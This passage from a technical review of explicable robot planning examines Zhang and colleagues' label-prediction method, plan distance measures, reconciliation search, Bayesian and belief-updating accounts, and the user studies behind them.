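Zhang and colleagues first tested the method without people. They generated rover problems on a grid of sixteen squares, and each problem had one to three resources, storage areas and squares to observe. To make the rover behave strangely, they gave it hidden goals, which were extra squares it had to visit that the imagined observer did not know about.

A rule assigned the labels in place of human labellers. An action got an empty label if it left the rover no closer to the public goal, measured by the length of a new plan from the rover's current state. Otherwise, the label depended mainly on the nearest target and whether the rover was carrying something. The label was also empty if two targets were equally near.

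After training on 1,000 samples with up to three hidden goals, the CRF predicted scores for 100 new ones. The predictions were generally between 50% and 150% of the true scores, and they hardly got worse when the rover had as many as six hidden goals. The researchers consider this effective, but a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get a predicted score of 0.3 or 0.9, which would make it hard to rank plans of similar quality. In the earlier version of the work, Zhang and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 1,900 samples made little difference, which they took as a sign that the method needs few examples. It could equally mean that a linear chain with these features cannot do much better, and they expected more general CRFs to improve the results.

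To test choosing among finished plans, Zhang and colleagues created 20 candidate plans for each public goal, giving each plan different hidden goals. The plans with the best predicted scores had higher true explicability than plans picked at random, except when there was at most one hidden goal. For predictability, the difference was significant at three of the six levels.

Random choice is a weak baseline. All rover actions are weighted equally, so a planner would normally choose the shortest candidate plan. That plan would probably have scored well too, without any learning, because the rule withheld labels mainly from actions that brought the public goal no closer.

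The test of guided search compared it with ordinary planning. Each of several trials had 100 problems, and the comparison covered only those where FF's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85. Guiding the search by explicability raised the explicability score significantly in every trial. Guiding it by predictability alone raised both the explicability and predictability scores.

Zhang and colleagues put the price of this improvement at about 10% longer plans. Their own figures for average plan length come out lower:

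| Trial | FF alone (steps) | FF with predicted labels (steps) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
| All six | 138.4 | 147.4 | 6.5% |

The increase exceeds 10% in only one trial. These plan lengths come from the runs in which predictability guided the search, and the paper reports no lengths for the runs guided by explicability. FF does not guarantee optimal plans, so the increase over the shortest possible plan may be larger than 6.5%.

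### Tests with people and block towers

The experiment with people used the robot that builds towers from light and heavy blocks. In one problem, a heavy block stood at one side of the table and the robot had to build a three-block tower. Its optimal plan was to put two light blocks on top of the heavy one. In the explicable plan, the robot moved the heavy block instead.

To train the CRF, Zhang and colleagues used 23 plans made and labeled by hand, each for a different problem with towers of three blocks. They copied each plan many times with the block names swapped, so that the CRF would not learn anything from the names. This gave about 15,000 training samples. The test used eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. For each problem, the researchers filmed the robot carrying out two plans, an optimal one from one planner and another from FF guided by the labels.

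Thirteen people recruited on campus watched the videos. They labelled every action and then rated how comprehensible each plan was, from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Optimal plans | Plans guided by labels |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). In the optimal plans, about two actions in nine made no sense to people, compared with one in 37 in the guided plans. The labels also agreed fairly well with the ratings. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for the guided plans and 0.67 for the optimal ones. The procedure may partly explain this agreement, because people rated each plan straight after labelling its actions and may have based the rating on those labels.

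The effect is large for a group of 13, and it held for towers taller than any in the training set. But Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which inexplicable plans were likely. In the training set, the optimal plan was less explicable than another plan in only 4 of the 23 problems. If that proportion were typical, and the method helped only in those cases, the average gain would fall from 19.5 percentage points to about 3.4. The study shows that the method can help when the optimal plan looks strange, but not how often that happens.

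It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning. People could not tell heavy blocks from light ones, so they presumably expected the robot to build the tower in as few moves as possible. A planner that treated all blocks as equally heavy would probably have produced much the same plans without any labels. Comparing the guided plans with that planner's, or with those of FF without the labels, would have settled the question, but the study included neither. The method should be most useful when the difference between the two models is harder to guess, but the experiment with people did not test such a case.

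The setting was also less demanding than the factory it was meant to represent. Participants only had to watch the robot, whereas a factory worker would glimpse it while doing something else. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much extra effort the guided plans required from the robot.

### A purpose is not always an expectation

The experiment used a single task label, "building tower", so people only had to decide whether to give each action this label or leave it blank. This is a much simpler judgement than the one in the rover example. The study did not test whether a CRF can learn to distinguish several tasks from people's labels.

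The scores also depend on how people understand the question. If they take it literally, they would label any action that serves a task. Breaking the light bulb is a one-action plan with an obvious purpose, so it would get the label "darken the room" and a perfect score of 1. The warehouse robot that takes the expensive tunnel would also score 1, although its distance from the expected plans is 2. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) interprets the label score this way, as a measure of whether the plan can be completed in some way that reaches the goal, rather than of how likely the observer is to infer the robot's plan.

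People in the block study left more than a fifth of the moves blank, even though the plans were optimal and every move helped to build the tower. They do not seem to have taken the question literally, and probably withheld the label from moves that seemed unnecessary to them. That brings the score closer to what explicable planning is meant to capture, but slightly different instructions might have changed the results. The study of joint plans avoided some of this ambiguity by asking people after each robot action whether it made sense.

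The score also counts every action equally. A plan of 20 actions scores 0.95 if its only inexplicable action is to break a light bulb, and 0.85 if the robot makes three harmless but pointless turns. If the two plans are otherwise equally good, the robot chooses the one that breaks the bulb. Zhang and colleagues present the score as one way to turn labels into a number, so a designer could give more weight to alarming actions. But people would then have to say how much each action bothered them.

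Because the score is a share, a robot could also raise it by adding actions that people understand. If the rover followed its first four actions with four more that all had a label, its score would rise from 3/4 to 7/8, whether or not the extra actions were needed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, especially when α is large, but they argue that people would be unlikely to label redundant actions as explicable, because a label depends on the context. That is plausible for people, but the planner relies on labels predicted by the CRF, and a linear-chain CRF uses little of the context. The formula r(1 + u) removes the incentive because it counts the actions without a label, and extra actions can't lower that count.

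## Measuring the distance between a plan and the expected plan

A robot that has M_h^R can compare its plans directly with the expected ones instead of relying on labels. The designer still has to decide how to measure the difference between two plans and how much extra plan cost the robot should accept to reduce that difference.

### How the trade-off weight works

The objective from Zhang and colleagues, C(π) + α · D(π, π′), combines the two decisions in a single sum, which the robot minimises.

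Suppose plan A costs 10 and has a distance of 5 from the expected plan, while plan B costs 13 and is exactly what the person expects. A's total is 10 + 5α and B's is 13. The totals are equal when α is 0.6, so the robot chooses A below that value and B above it.

The weight sets how much each unit of distance counts, so its value depends on the units. If the designer rescaled the distances so that A's was 0.5 instead of 5, the robot would switch to B at α = 6. A weight that works well with one measure of distance does not indicate the right weight for another.

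With a weighted sum, the robot never chooses some reasonable compromises, whatever the value of α. Suppose plan C costs 12 and has a distance of 2. Neither A nor B is better than C on both cost and distance. But C's total of 12 + 2α is lower than A's only if α is above 2/3, and lower than B's only if α is below 1/2. A designer who wants the robot to consider plans like C can set a cost limit and have the robot choose the closest plan within it. With a limit of 12, the robot chooses C.

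The cost term matters when the expected plan is possible but has a very high cost. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot on a grid where some squares have glass floors. Crossing glass is hard for the robot, but the person doesn't know this and expects it to drive straight across. With the weighted sum, the robot takes a detour when the extra cost of the glass is greater than α times the detour's distance from the expected route.

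### Actions, causal links and states

Kulkarni and colleagues use three measures from research on diverse planning, where a planner offers people a set of plans that differ from one another. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans, A(π) and A(π′):

D_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

One way to measure the distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan is to take the share of all their actions that occur in only one of the plans. The order of the actions and the number of times the robot repeats them don't affect this distance.

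The causal-link distance uses the same formula with sets of causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and the next action, which has that fact as a precondition. When the Fetch robot tucks in its arm and then drives, the tucked arm links the two actions.

The state-sequence distance compares the situation after the first action of one plan with the situation after the first action of the other, then does the same for the second action, and so on. The difference between two states s and s′ is d(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|, the share of facts that are true in only one of them. If the longer plan has n actions and the shorter one n′, then

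D_S = (1/n) · [ d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(sₙ′, s′ₙ′) + (n − n′) ].

The last term gives the maximum difference of 1 to every state in the longer plan that has no counterpart.

On the grid with glass floors, the person expects four moves and the robot's optimal plan has six. The plans contain seven different moves between them and share three, so the action distance is 4/7. They share one of seven causal links, so the causal-link distance is 6/7. The state distance is 4/5. Both routes pass through the same square just before the goal, but the robot gets there two moves later than expected, so the formula does not count it as a match.

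### A lane change with the signal last

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the order of actions can decide whether a lane change makes sense. In a simplified version made up to illustrate the measures, a person expects a car to switch on its signal and then make three sideways moves, but the car makes the three moves first and signals last. The only facts are the car's position, from 0 to 3, and whether the signal is on. In the person's model, the car has to signal before it moves.

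The action distance is 0, because both plans contain the same four actions.

The expected plan has three causal links: the signal allows the first move, the first move puts the car in position for the second, and the second puts it in position for the third. The car's plan has only the last two, so the plans share two links out of three and the causal-link distance is 1/3.

For the state distance, the comparison after each action looks like this:

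| After action | Expected state | Actual state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 0, signal on | Position 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Position 1, signal on | Position 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Position 2, signal on | Position 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Position 3, signal on | Position 3, signal on | 0 |

The average is 3/4, so the state distance is 0.75.

If a person expects a car to signal before changing lanes and it signals afterward, the action distance is still zero because it ignores the order of actions. The late signal is useless to the driver behind, so when order matters, the designer needs a measure that accounts for it.

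A measure that depends on order can still rank plans badly. Suppose another car signals, waits briefly in its lane and then makes the three moves. Most drivers would see nothing wrong with this. The wait changes none of the facts, but it delays every later state by one step and adds an action that the person did not expect. It also removes the causal link between the signal and the first move, because a causal link can only connect an action to the one right after it.

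| Measure | Signals last | Signals, waits, then moves |
|---|---|---|
| Action distance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Causal-link distance | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| State distance | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1.08 | 1.13 |

The sum of the three distances puts the considerate driver, who waits, slightly further from the expected plan than the driver who signals too late. The causal-link distance would distinguish the two if links could connect an action to any later action. It would then be 0 for the considerate driver and 3/5 for the driver who signals too late.

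### Learning how much each difference matters

Kulkarni and colleagues do not assume that the three distances count equally. They let people's judgements decide, in four steps:

1. People watch a set of the robot's plans and give each action a 1 if it makes sense to them and a 0 if it does not. The plan's score is the share of actions with a 1.
2. For each of these plans, a program finds the closest expected plan, meaning the optimal plan in M_h^R with the smallest combined distance.
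3. It records the action, causal-link and state distances between the two.
4. A regression model learns to predict the plan's score from these three numbers.

The researchers call the result the "explicability distance", although it is a predicted score and higher values are better. With suitable training examples, the model could learn that a state distance of 0.75 is a bad sign in a lane change when the action distance is 0, and that moderate values of both are harmless.

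They tried four kinds of regression on two tasks, a simulated car and a delivery robot. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions account for.

| Type of regression | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Single decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ridge regression multiplies each distance by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts plans by a series of tests, such as whether the state distance is above 0.5. The forest did best on both tasks, and the researchers used it in their planner.

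Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the model predicts people's scores "with a high accuracy", but they describe R² as a measure of fit, report it after training and mention no plans held back for testing. The R² values of 0.90 and 0.75 therefore probably show how well the forest reproduces the scores it was trained on. A flexible model can do that well and still predict new scores poorly. The forest's large advantage over ridge regression could mean that people do not simply add up differences, or that the forest overfitted the training data.

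Holding back some ratings at random would not have solved the problem. The car data had 159 ratings of only 40 plans, so most plans would have appeared in both the training set and the test set. The 0.90 does suggest that people agreed. The forest predicts a single score for each plan, so it could not have fitted the ratings this closely if people had given the same plan very different scores.

### Reconciliation search

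The learned model can score a plan, but the robot still has to find a plan with a high score. Kulkarni and colleagues added a procedure called reconciliation search to Fast Downward, a widely used planner. It keeps a list of states to explore, which at first contains only the initial state, and works as follows:

1. The search takes from the list the state whose plan so far has the highest predicted score.
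2. If this state satisfies the goal, the search saves the plan.
3. It looks at every state that the robot can reach from there with one more action, and adds those within the cost limit to the list.
4. If it has already explored one of these states, it puts the state back on the list only if the latest action raises the predicted score.
5. It returns to step 1 and continues until the list is empty.

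To score an unfinished plan, the search compares it with a sequence of actions that leads to the same state in M_h^R. Sreedharan and colleagues mention several options, including the beginning of an expected plan, an optimal sequence for reaching the state, or any valid sequence that reaches it. The regression model was trained on complete plans, so its predictions for unfinished ones are less certain.

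A planner that minimises cost can stop early because adding actions to a plan only raises its cost. Once the planner has a complete plan with a cost of 10, it can discard every unfinished plan that already costs more. An explicability score, however, can fall when an action is added, as with the car that signals only after parking, or rise if the new action explains an earlier one.

Suppose one unfinished plan has a predicted score of 0.8 and another has 0.6. The search extends the first plan, and the last action lowers its score to 0.75. This is still the highest score on the list, so the plan becomes the first solution. But the other plan's last action would raise its score to 0.9. The search finds this better plan only because it continues after the first solution.

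A designer can stop the search at any time and use the best plan found so far. To be sure of finding the best plan within the length limit, though, the search may have to check a very large number of plans. With four possible actions at each step and a limit of twelve steps, there are up to 4¹² full-length sequences, or about 17 million.

The cost limit also plays the role of α in this procedure. The objective in the short version of the paper, which Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2019, adds the cost of the plan and the cost of being inexplicable, with no separate weight. The search looks for higher scores among plans within the cost limit and does not compute this sum. If A and B were the only plans, the search would choose A with a limit of 12 and B with a limit of 13.

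### Tests with a simulated car

In the first test, an autonomous car shared a simulated road with cars driven by people. It had to change lanes, obey speed limits and take turns at junctions. The researchers generated 40 plans for 16 problems, some of them deliberately strange. Twenty licensed drivers each rated eight plans, except one who rated seven.

The same people answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and a designer used the majority answers to build M_h^R. For example, the car in M_h^R cannot speed up or slow down while moving sideways. At a four-way stop, it goes when its turn comes instead of waiting until the junction is completely clear. The designer left out two questions on which opinions were divided. At least one question asked what the car "should" do, so the model probably describes how people think a car should drive as much as how they would expect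 an autonomous car to drive.

The evaluation used 13 problems and a high cost limit so that the search could find the most explicable plans. Ten people rated these plans and the optimal ones in the same way as before. The explicable plan got the higher average score for every problem. If neither kind of plan had an advantage and the problems were independent, this would happen about once in 8,000 attempts.

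In seven of the problems the explicable plan had a higher cost than the optimal one, and in the other six the costs were equal. An ordinary planner could have found an equally explicable plan in those six, but only by chance, because it does not distinguish between optimal plans. The lane change is one such case if every action has the same cost, since the order of signalling then makes no difference to the total. Because the cost limit was high, the results show what the method can achieve when cost is barely restricted. They do not show how much explicability a robot could gain from a small increase in cost.

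The ratings are better evidence for the method than the R² of 0.90 because they come from people who judged the finished plans. However, they do not show that the regression was necessary, because the study compared the explicable plans only with optimal ones. A planner that minimised the state distance alone, or the plain sum of the three distances, might have received similar ratings without training data.

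### Tests with a delivery robot

The second test used a Fetch robot that carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Its optimal plan was often to take a device and a cup together, but the cup could tip over and spill on the device. The explicable plan was to deliver them separately.

Here an expert in the task wrote both models. In M_h^R, actions that people might consider risky, such as carrying a cup and a device on the same tray, had a higher cost. The training data consisted of 40 samples, and two people rated each plan. Nine people then rated plans for eight new problems. They gave the explicable plans higher scores and gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices. All the explicable plans had a higher cost than the optimal ones because the robot had to make extra trips. The version published in 2019 reports only this test.

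This is a weak example of explicable planning because the person is right about the spill. As with the broken light bulb, a designer could correct the costs in M^R, and the optimal plan might then be to make separate trips. The car study has some of the same ambiguity, since a late signal is bad driving whatever people believe about the car.

### Extra cost in the person's model

The routes in the warehouse example needed no regression, because the difference in cost was enough to compare them. If C_h is the cost of a plan in M_h^R and C_h* is the cost of an optimal plan there, this distance is

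D(π) = C_h(π) − C_h*.

The difference in cost between the robot's plan and an expected plan measures how wasteful the robot's plan looks to the person. All the expected plans have the same cost, so the robot does not have to search for the closest one.

This distance also makes the weighted objective easy to minimise. The term C_h* is the same for every plan, so the robot can drop it and minimise C(π) + α · C_h(π). Because both costs are sums over actions, an ordinary planner can minimise this objective if each action's cost is set to its cost in M^R plus α times its cost in M_h^R.

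In the dark room, the totals are 3 + 3α for breaking the bulb and 9 + 2α for using the switch, so the robot uses the switch if α is above 6. That threshold is high for such an obvious choice because breaking the bulb has an extra cost of only 1 in the person's model. This may be a fair estimate of the effort involved, but it hardly reflects how alarming the action is.

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) uses an exponential version, exp(|C_h(π) − C_h*|). An optimal plan scores 1, a plan that costs one unit more scores 2.7, and one that costs five units more scores 148. Large differences therefore dominate any average. In one of the paper's test domains, where people wrongly believed that a robot could move diagonally on a grid, the average score was 3,572 and the standard deviation was more than three times as large,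 so a few problems must have accounted for most of the total.

The distance is infinite if the robot's plan would not work in M_h^R. To exclude such plans, the 2020 paper merges the two models into one planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for what is true in the robot's model and one for what the person believes. The robot can take an action only if the action's preconditions hold in both copies, and the action then changes each copy according to the corresponding model. Assuming that every action costs 1 in both models, Kulkarni and colleagues prove that an optimal plan for this problem is a most explicable plan.

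For the Fetch robot with the block, the solution is the robot's own four-step plan. The person thinks the tuck is possible but unnecessary, so the plan works in both models. Its one extra step gives it a score of 2.7.

The cost difference depends heavily on how the designer writes M_h^R. In the lane change, the person's model makes signalling a precondition for moving, so the plan in which the car signals last has an infinite distance. If the designer drops the precondition because a car can physically change lanes without signalling, both plans have four actions and the same cost, and the distance falls to 0, even though the person is just as surprised. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the measure assumes the robot knows the person's costs exactly and that people care only about cost.

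### Where the measures mislead

The action and causal-link distances depend on the names of actions. In the car study, some actions had different names in the two models, and the researchers had to match them by hand before they could compare plans. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (Bryce, 2014) gives an example of two plans that follow the same road but use different trucks, where the choice of truck makes no difference to the task. The plans have no action in common, so the action distance is 1, the maximum, even though a person waiting for the delivery would probably not notice the difference.

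In another of Bryce's examples, a vehicle drives into a side road and back before continuing. The formula gives this plan an action distance of 1/2 from the direct route. Bryce considers this misleading because the side trip does not help reach the goal. He proposes a measure based on landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. A landmark can include alternatives, such as passing through one of four towns, and the measure compares which alternatives the plans use. By this measure, the side trip and the change of truck both have a distance of 0, while a route through a different town has a distance of 1.

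Bryce's correction suits diverse planning, where an analyst gains little from a second plan that differs only by a pointless detour. In explicable planning, however, pointless detours are what puzzle people. The landmark distance would solve the problem of the trucks but hide the side trip, so a measure that works well for diverse planning can't simply replace the others in explicable planning.

The state distance depends on which facts the designer includes. Suppose the description of the lane change also contained ten facts that stay the same, such as the speed limit and the presence of a parked police car. The difference between each of the first three pairs of states would fall from 1 to 3/13, and the state distance of the car that signals last would drop from 0.75 to 0.17. A regression model can adjust to this within a single task, but not if the designer later adds facts or applies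 the model to another task. The formula also exaggerates delays, as it did for the car that waited.

Researchers in diverse planning have looked for measures with a firmer basis. Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, found that existing measures can give inconsistent results for the same plans. They define the distance between two plans by how surprising one is to someone who already has the other. They estimate this surprise with file compression programs, so it measures the information one plan adds to the other. Explicability also depends on what a person believes about robots, which these programs don't take into account. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that measures based only on the structure of plans can miss why two plans differ, and proposes two that draw on the meaning of the task.

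Other errors come from the models, and changing the formula cannot correct them. Kulkarni and colleagues imagine a robot that drives straight to its goal while making an ear-piercing noise. If neither model includes the noise, the plan's distance is 0 by every measure. The set of expected plans can also be too large, since it includes every optimal plan in M_h^R. On a large warehouse floor, a robot that turned after every square would take no more moves than one that turned once. Its zigzag would therefore count as an expected plan, with a distance of 0 by any of these measures, even if everyone watching thought the robot was faulty.

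The opposite problem arises when the person has one particular plan in mind. The robot compares its plan with the closest expected plan, which may not be the one the person is thinking of. For example, if turning early and turning late both count as expected plans, a robot that turns early has a computed distance of 0 but still surprises a person who expected it to turn late. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that the closest plan is only a stand-in, and that a distance learned from it can only approximate the one people use.

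## Expectations that are uncertain or change during the task

To measure how far a plan is from the expected one, a robot needs the model M_h^R, which a designer has to obtain. Norms and protocols are the easiest source. For example, a traffic code describes how a task normally goes, but it does not cover what a passenger believes about an autonomous car's brakes.

A questionnaire can cover such beliefs, but people then have to describe expectations they may never have put into words. When people disagree, the designer also has to choose whose expectations to use, and in the study with the simulated car the designer went with the majority. If, for example, 60 out of 100 passengers expected the car to cross a junction as soon as its turn came and 40 expected it to wait until the junction was clear, a model based on the majority would be wrong for those 40.

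Labels record how people react to what the robot does. They show that an action looked odd, but not which belief made it look odd, so the robot can't infer what else people with that belief would expect. The same limit applies to other models trained on people's reactions. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses a network of probabilities to predict how competent a moving robot seems to people. It reports that changing the behaviour of robots that navigated poorly raised their perceived competence by 83%. This method is useful for repairing a bad impression, but it does not give the robot a model of what people think it can do.

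Expectations collected for one robot may not apply well to another. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* compared three household robots and found that the more human a robot looked, the more often people expected explanations that referred to mental capacities.

The robot can keep several candidate models and give each a probability. For the split over the junction, it would give one model a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. It can then look for a plan that makes sense in both models, and change the probabilities as it learns more. The designer still has to list the candidates, so a belief that nobody thought of will be missing from all of them.

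### When a surprise teaches and when it baffles

In their 2020 Bayesian account, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the observer also thinks in this way. The person has several models of the robot in mind, each with a probability. One extra model, M⁰, stands for the possibility that the person does not understand the robot at all, perhaps because it has broken down. Under M⁰ the robot might do anything, so every possible behaviour has the same small probability. When the person sees the start of a plan, the probabilities change by Bayes' rule:

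P(M | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | M) · P(M).

The explicability of the prefix is the total probability of all the models except M⁰. Behaviour is explicable if the person can attribute it to some model they had considered, even one they thought unlikely.

The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm before it drives. In a hypothetical example of uncertain expectations, a person is fairly sure that the robot can drive with its arm out, but has heard that some robots can't.

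| The person's model | Probability before | Chance of a tuck in this model | Probability after the tuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can drive with its arm out | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The robot has to tuck first | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| M⁰ | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The tuck was unlikely, but the person now has a good explanation for it, and the explicability score is still 0.98. Another person, who has never thought of a tucking requirement, starts with a probability of 0.99 for the first model and 0.01 for M⁰. The same tuck raises this person's probability for M⁰ to 0.17, and the score falls to 0.83. A fixed distance from the expected three-step plan would be the same for both people, since the robot takes one extra action either way.

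The fixed distance is a special case of this account. Suppose the person has only one model besides M⁰ and expects lower-cost plans to be more likely, with P(π | M) ∝ exp(−βC(π)). The parameter β sets how strongly the person expects low-cost plans. At β = 0, all plans are equally likely, so the model is the same as M⁰. When β is very large, almost all the probability is on optimal plans. For any β in between, the score ranks complete plans in the same order as their extra cost in M_h^R.

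The Bayesian score also depends on what else the robot could have done. Suppose β is 1, the optimal plan is the only alternative, and the robot's plan costs 2 more. The person's model then gives the robot's plan a probability of 0.12. If there are also four plans that cost only 1 more than the optimum, the probability drops to 0.05, although the distance is still 2. The score also falls if M⁰ gives the plan about the same probability in both cases. The person has more reason to be surprised because the robot passed over more plans that were better than the one it chose.

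To test this, Sreedharan and colleagues showed people two nearly identical maps with the same roundabout route. One map had more routes close to the expected straight line. The 22 people included in the analysis rated the robot's route 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on that map and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and the researchers had excluded a third of the responses because those people had not described a straight line as the expected route.

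Another prediction is that people will find a plan about equally explicable whether it fits one of their models or several. Using maps of the office with the coffee and the mail, the researchers calculated a score of 0.991 for a route that could lead to either and 0.990 for one that could lead only to coffee. Two groups of just over 30 people rated their surprise at these routes 2.2 and 1.9, respectively, on a seven-point scale. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), but the groups could easily have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

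The account measures behaviour after the fact, and Sreedharan and colleagues left finding high-scoring plans to later work. It also covers only single encounters. If a person carried their probabilities over from one day to the next, a few strange trips would convince them that the robot was broken. Kulkarni and colleagues had suggested instead that people are less surprised when they see the same odd behaviour again.

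### Planning for a belief that changes

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Akkamahadevi Hanni and Yu Zhang present a planning method based on belief updating, since people revise their expectations while a robot works. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that is useful.

In their main example, a robot retrieves four valuables, A to D, from a burning building while a person supervises. The supervisor knows the layout and where the fire is, and expects the shortest route, which collects D, C, A and B in that order. But the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near the fire, so its optimal plan is C, D, A, B. When it goes to C first, the supervisor may guess that it is avoiding the fire. The plan then becomes confusing again when the robot crosses a short passage beside the flames on its way to A. An active explicable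 plan collects C, D, B and A and goes around that passage. This is slightly worse for the robot than the optimal plan, but the detour fits what the supervisor has just learned.

The planner scores every action by how likely the person is to expect it at that moment. For each candidate model M, it generates the plans that lead from the current state to the goal and cost at most slightly more than the optimum. It gives them probabilities that fall with their extra cost:

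P(π′ | M) ∝ exp(−β[C(π′) − C*]).

This is a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics in which states with higher energy are less likely. With β = 1, a plan that costs one unit more than the optimum is about 37% as likely as an optimal plan, and one that costs three units more is about 5% as likely. The chance that the person expects action aₜ, written P(aₜ | M), is the total probability of the plans that begin with it. The score of a plan with T actions is the average

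E_A(π) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M bₜ(M) · P(aₜ | M),

where bₜ(M) is the probability that the person holds model M at step t. The robot chooses the plan with the highest E_A(π) − γC(π). Because γ applies to the cost and not to the explicability score, it works like 1/α.

After each action, the planner predicts how the belief changes. Hanni and Zhang assume that the person forms a temporary model R that would account for the latest action, and then combines it with the model M′ they held before:

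bₜ(M) ∝ Σ bₜ₋₁(M′) · P(R) · P(aₜ | R) · P(M | M′, R),

where the sum covers all combinations of M′ and R. The last factor describes how readily people give up an old model when an action points to a new one.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the supervisor in the burning building considers only two models, one in which the robot is heat-proof (initial probability 0.8) and one in which it is sensitive to heat (0.2). In the heat-proof model, the lowest-cost plan starts with D and has a cost of 20, and the lowest-cost plan that starts with C has a cost of 21. In the heat-sensitive model, the lowest-cost plan starts with C and has a cost of 24, and the lowest-cost plan that starts with D has a cost of 27. These numbers are invented, and β is 1.

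1. The robot goes to C. The chance of this is e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.27, in the heat-proof model and 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, in the heat-sensitive one.
2. If the temporary model gives both possibilities an equal chance at first, the action makes heat sensitivity 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78%, likely.
3. Suppose the supervisor adopts the temporary model half the time and otherwise keeps the old one. The new probability of heat sensitivity is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.78, or 0.49.

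Next, the robot has to choose between the hot passage and the detour. If the detour costs 2 more than the passage in the heat-proof model and 2 less in the heat-sensitive one, the supervisor expects the detour with probability 0.12 under the first model and 0.88 under the second. The overall probability is 0.27 under the initial belief and 0.49 after the trip to C. A planner that treats the belief as fixed would still use 0.27 and therefore undervalue the detour.

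The formula scores action t using the belief bₜ, which already includes the effect of that action. This gives the surprising trip to C a score of 0.60, while the belief the supervisor held just before the trip would give 0.41. The higher score describes how the action looks once the person has had time to make sense of it, so it may be too high if the person reacts at once.

### What the taxi schedules led people to believe

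Hanni and Zhang first tested the method on simulated block-stacking problems. They chose four facts about the robot that a person might not know, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Over ten problems, the simulated belief moved slowly towards the robot's true model because almost any action fitted some plan in every model. In four further problems, the active explicable plans had the same cost as the optimal ones, while the cost of conventional explicable plans was one or two units higher. But in three of the four, the active plan scored the same as the optimal plan, so these problems give little evidence of what the method adds.

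In the test with people, a taxi had to collect four of eight guests, one at a time, and take them to a convention centre. Guests further away paid double. The 60 online participants learned that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy and made long trips expensive. Each group of 20 watched one schedule unfold and estimated the traffic after each step.

| Schedule | Guests, in order | Payoff | E_A | What people concluded about the traffic |
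|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Far, near, far, near | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable | Four far | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light (wrong) |
| Active explicable | Far, then three near | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy (correct) |

The conventional explicable schedule did what people expected of a taxi in light traffic, but it lost money and left them with a false belief. The active schedule earned 1.0 less than the optimal payoff, about 13% of the explicable schedule's shortfall, and achieved roughly half of the explicable schedule's gain in explicability. It also led people to the right conclusion, although the objective does not reward true beliefs. The robot benefits from changing a belief only if the change makes its later, higher-payoff actions less surprising.

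Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on mental workload. The active schedule scored better than the optimal one (p = 0.016). Its advantage over the explicable schedule (p = 0.064) is significant only at the looser threshold of 0.10 that Hanni and Zhang used. They found this second result somewhat surprising, since one might expect a person who has to revise a belief to work harder.

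Each group saw only one schedule, so the study can't separate the effect of the planning method from that of the choice of guests. A schedule that changes once, from far to near, may be easier to follow than one that alternates, whichever planner produced it. Hanni and Zhang also report no ratings of how expected each schedule was. Their claim that the active schedule is nearly as explicable as the conventional one is based on the planner's own score, which assumes that people update their beliefs as the formula predicts.

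The method has no equivalent of M⁰, so it can't represent a person who has stopped understanding the robot. It assumes the person sees every action and that the robot's true model is among the candidates. The list of candidates also doubles with each fact the person might have wrong, so ten such facts give 1,024 models.

People may not update as rationally as either account assumes. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built an agent that allows for two common biases. A person taught the virtual agent a rule for sorting cards, and the agent compared the person's choice of cards with the choices biased and unbiased teachers would make. When it inferred that the person probably misunderstood its knowledge, it addressed the misunderstanding directly. The 30 participants in the analysis then chose more informative cards than with two simpler agents, and rated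 the feedback as more useful (3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others). They were no more confident and did not finish significantly faster. The result supports tracking a person's beliefs about a machine, particularly by using the person's actions as evidence, which the taxi planner does not do. But the agent responded with messages and did not have to choose an explicable plan.

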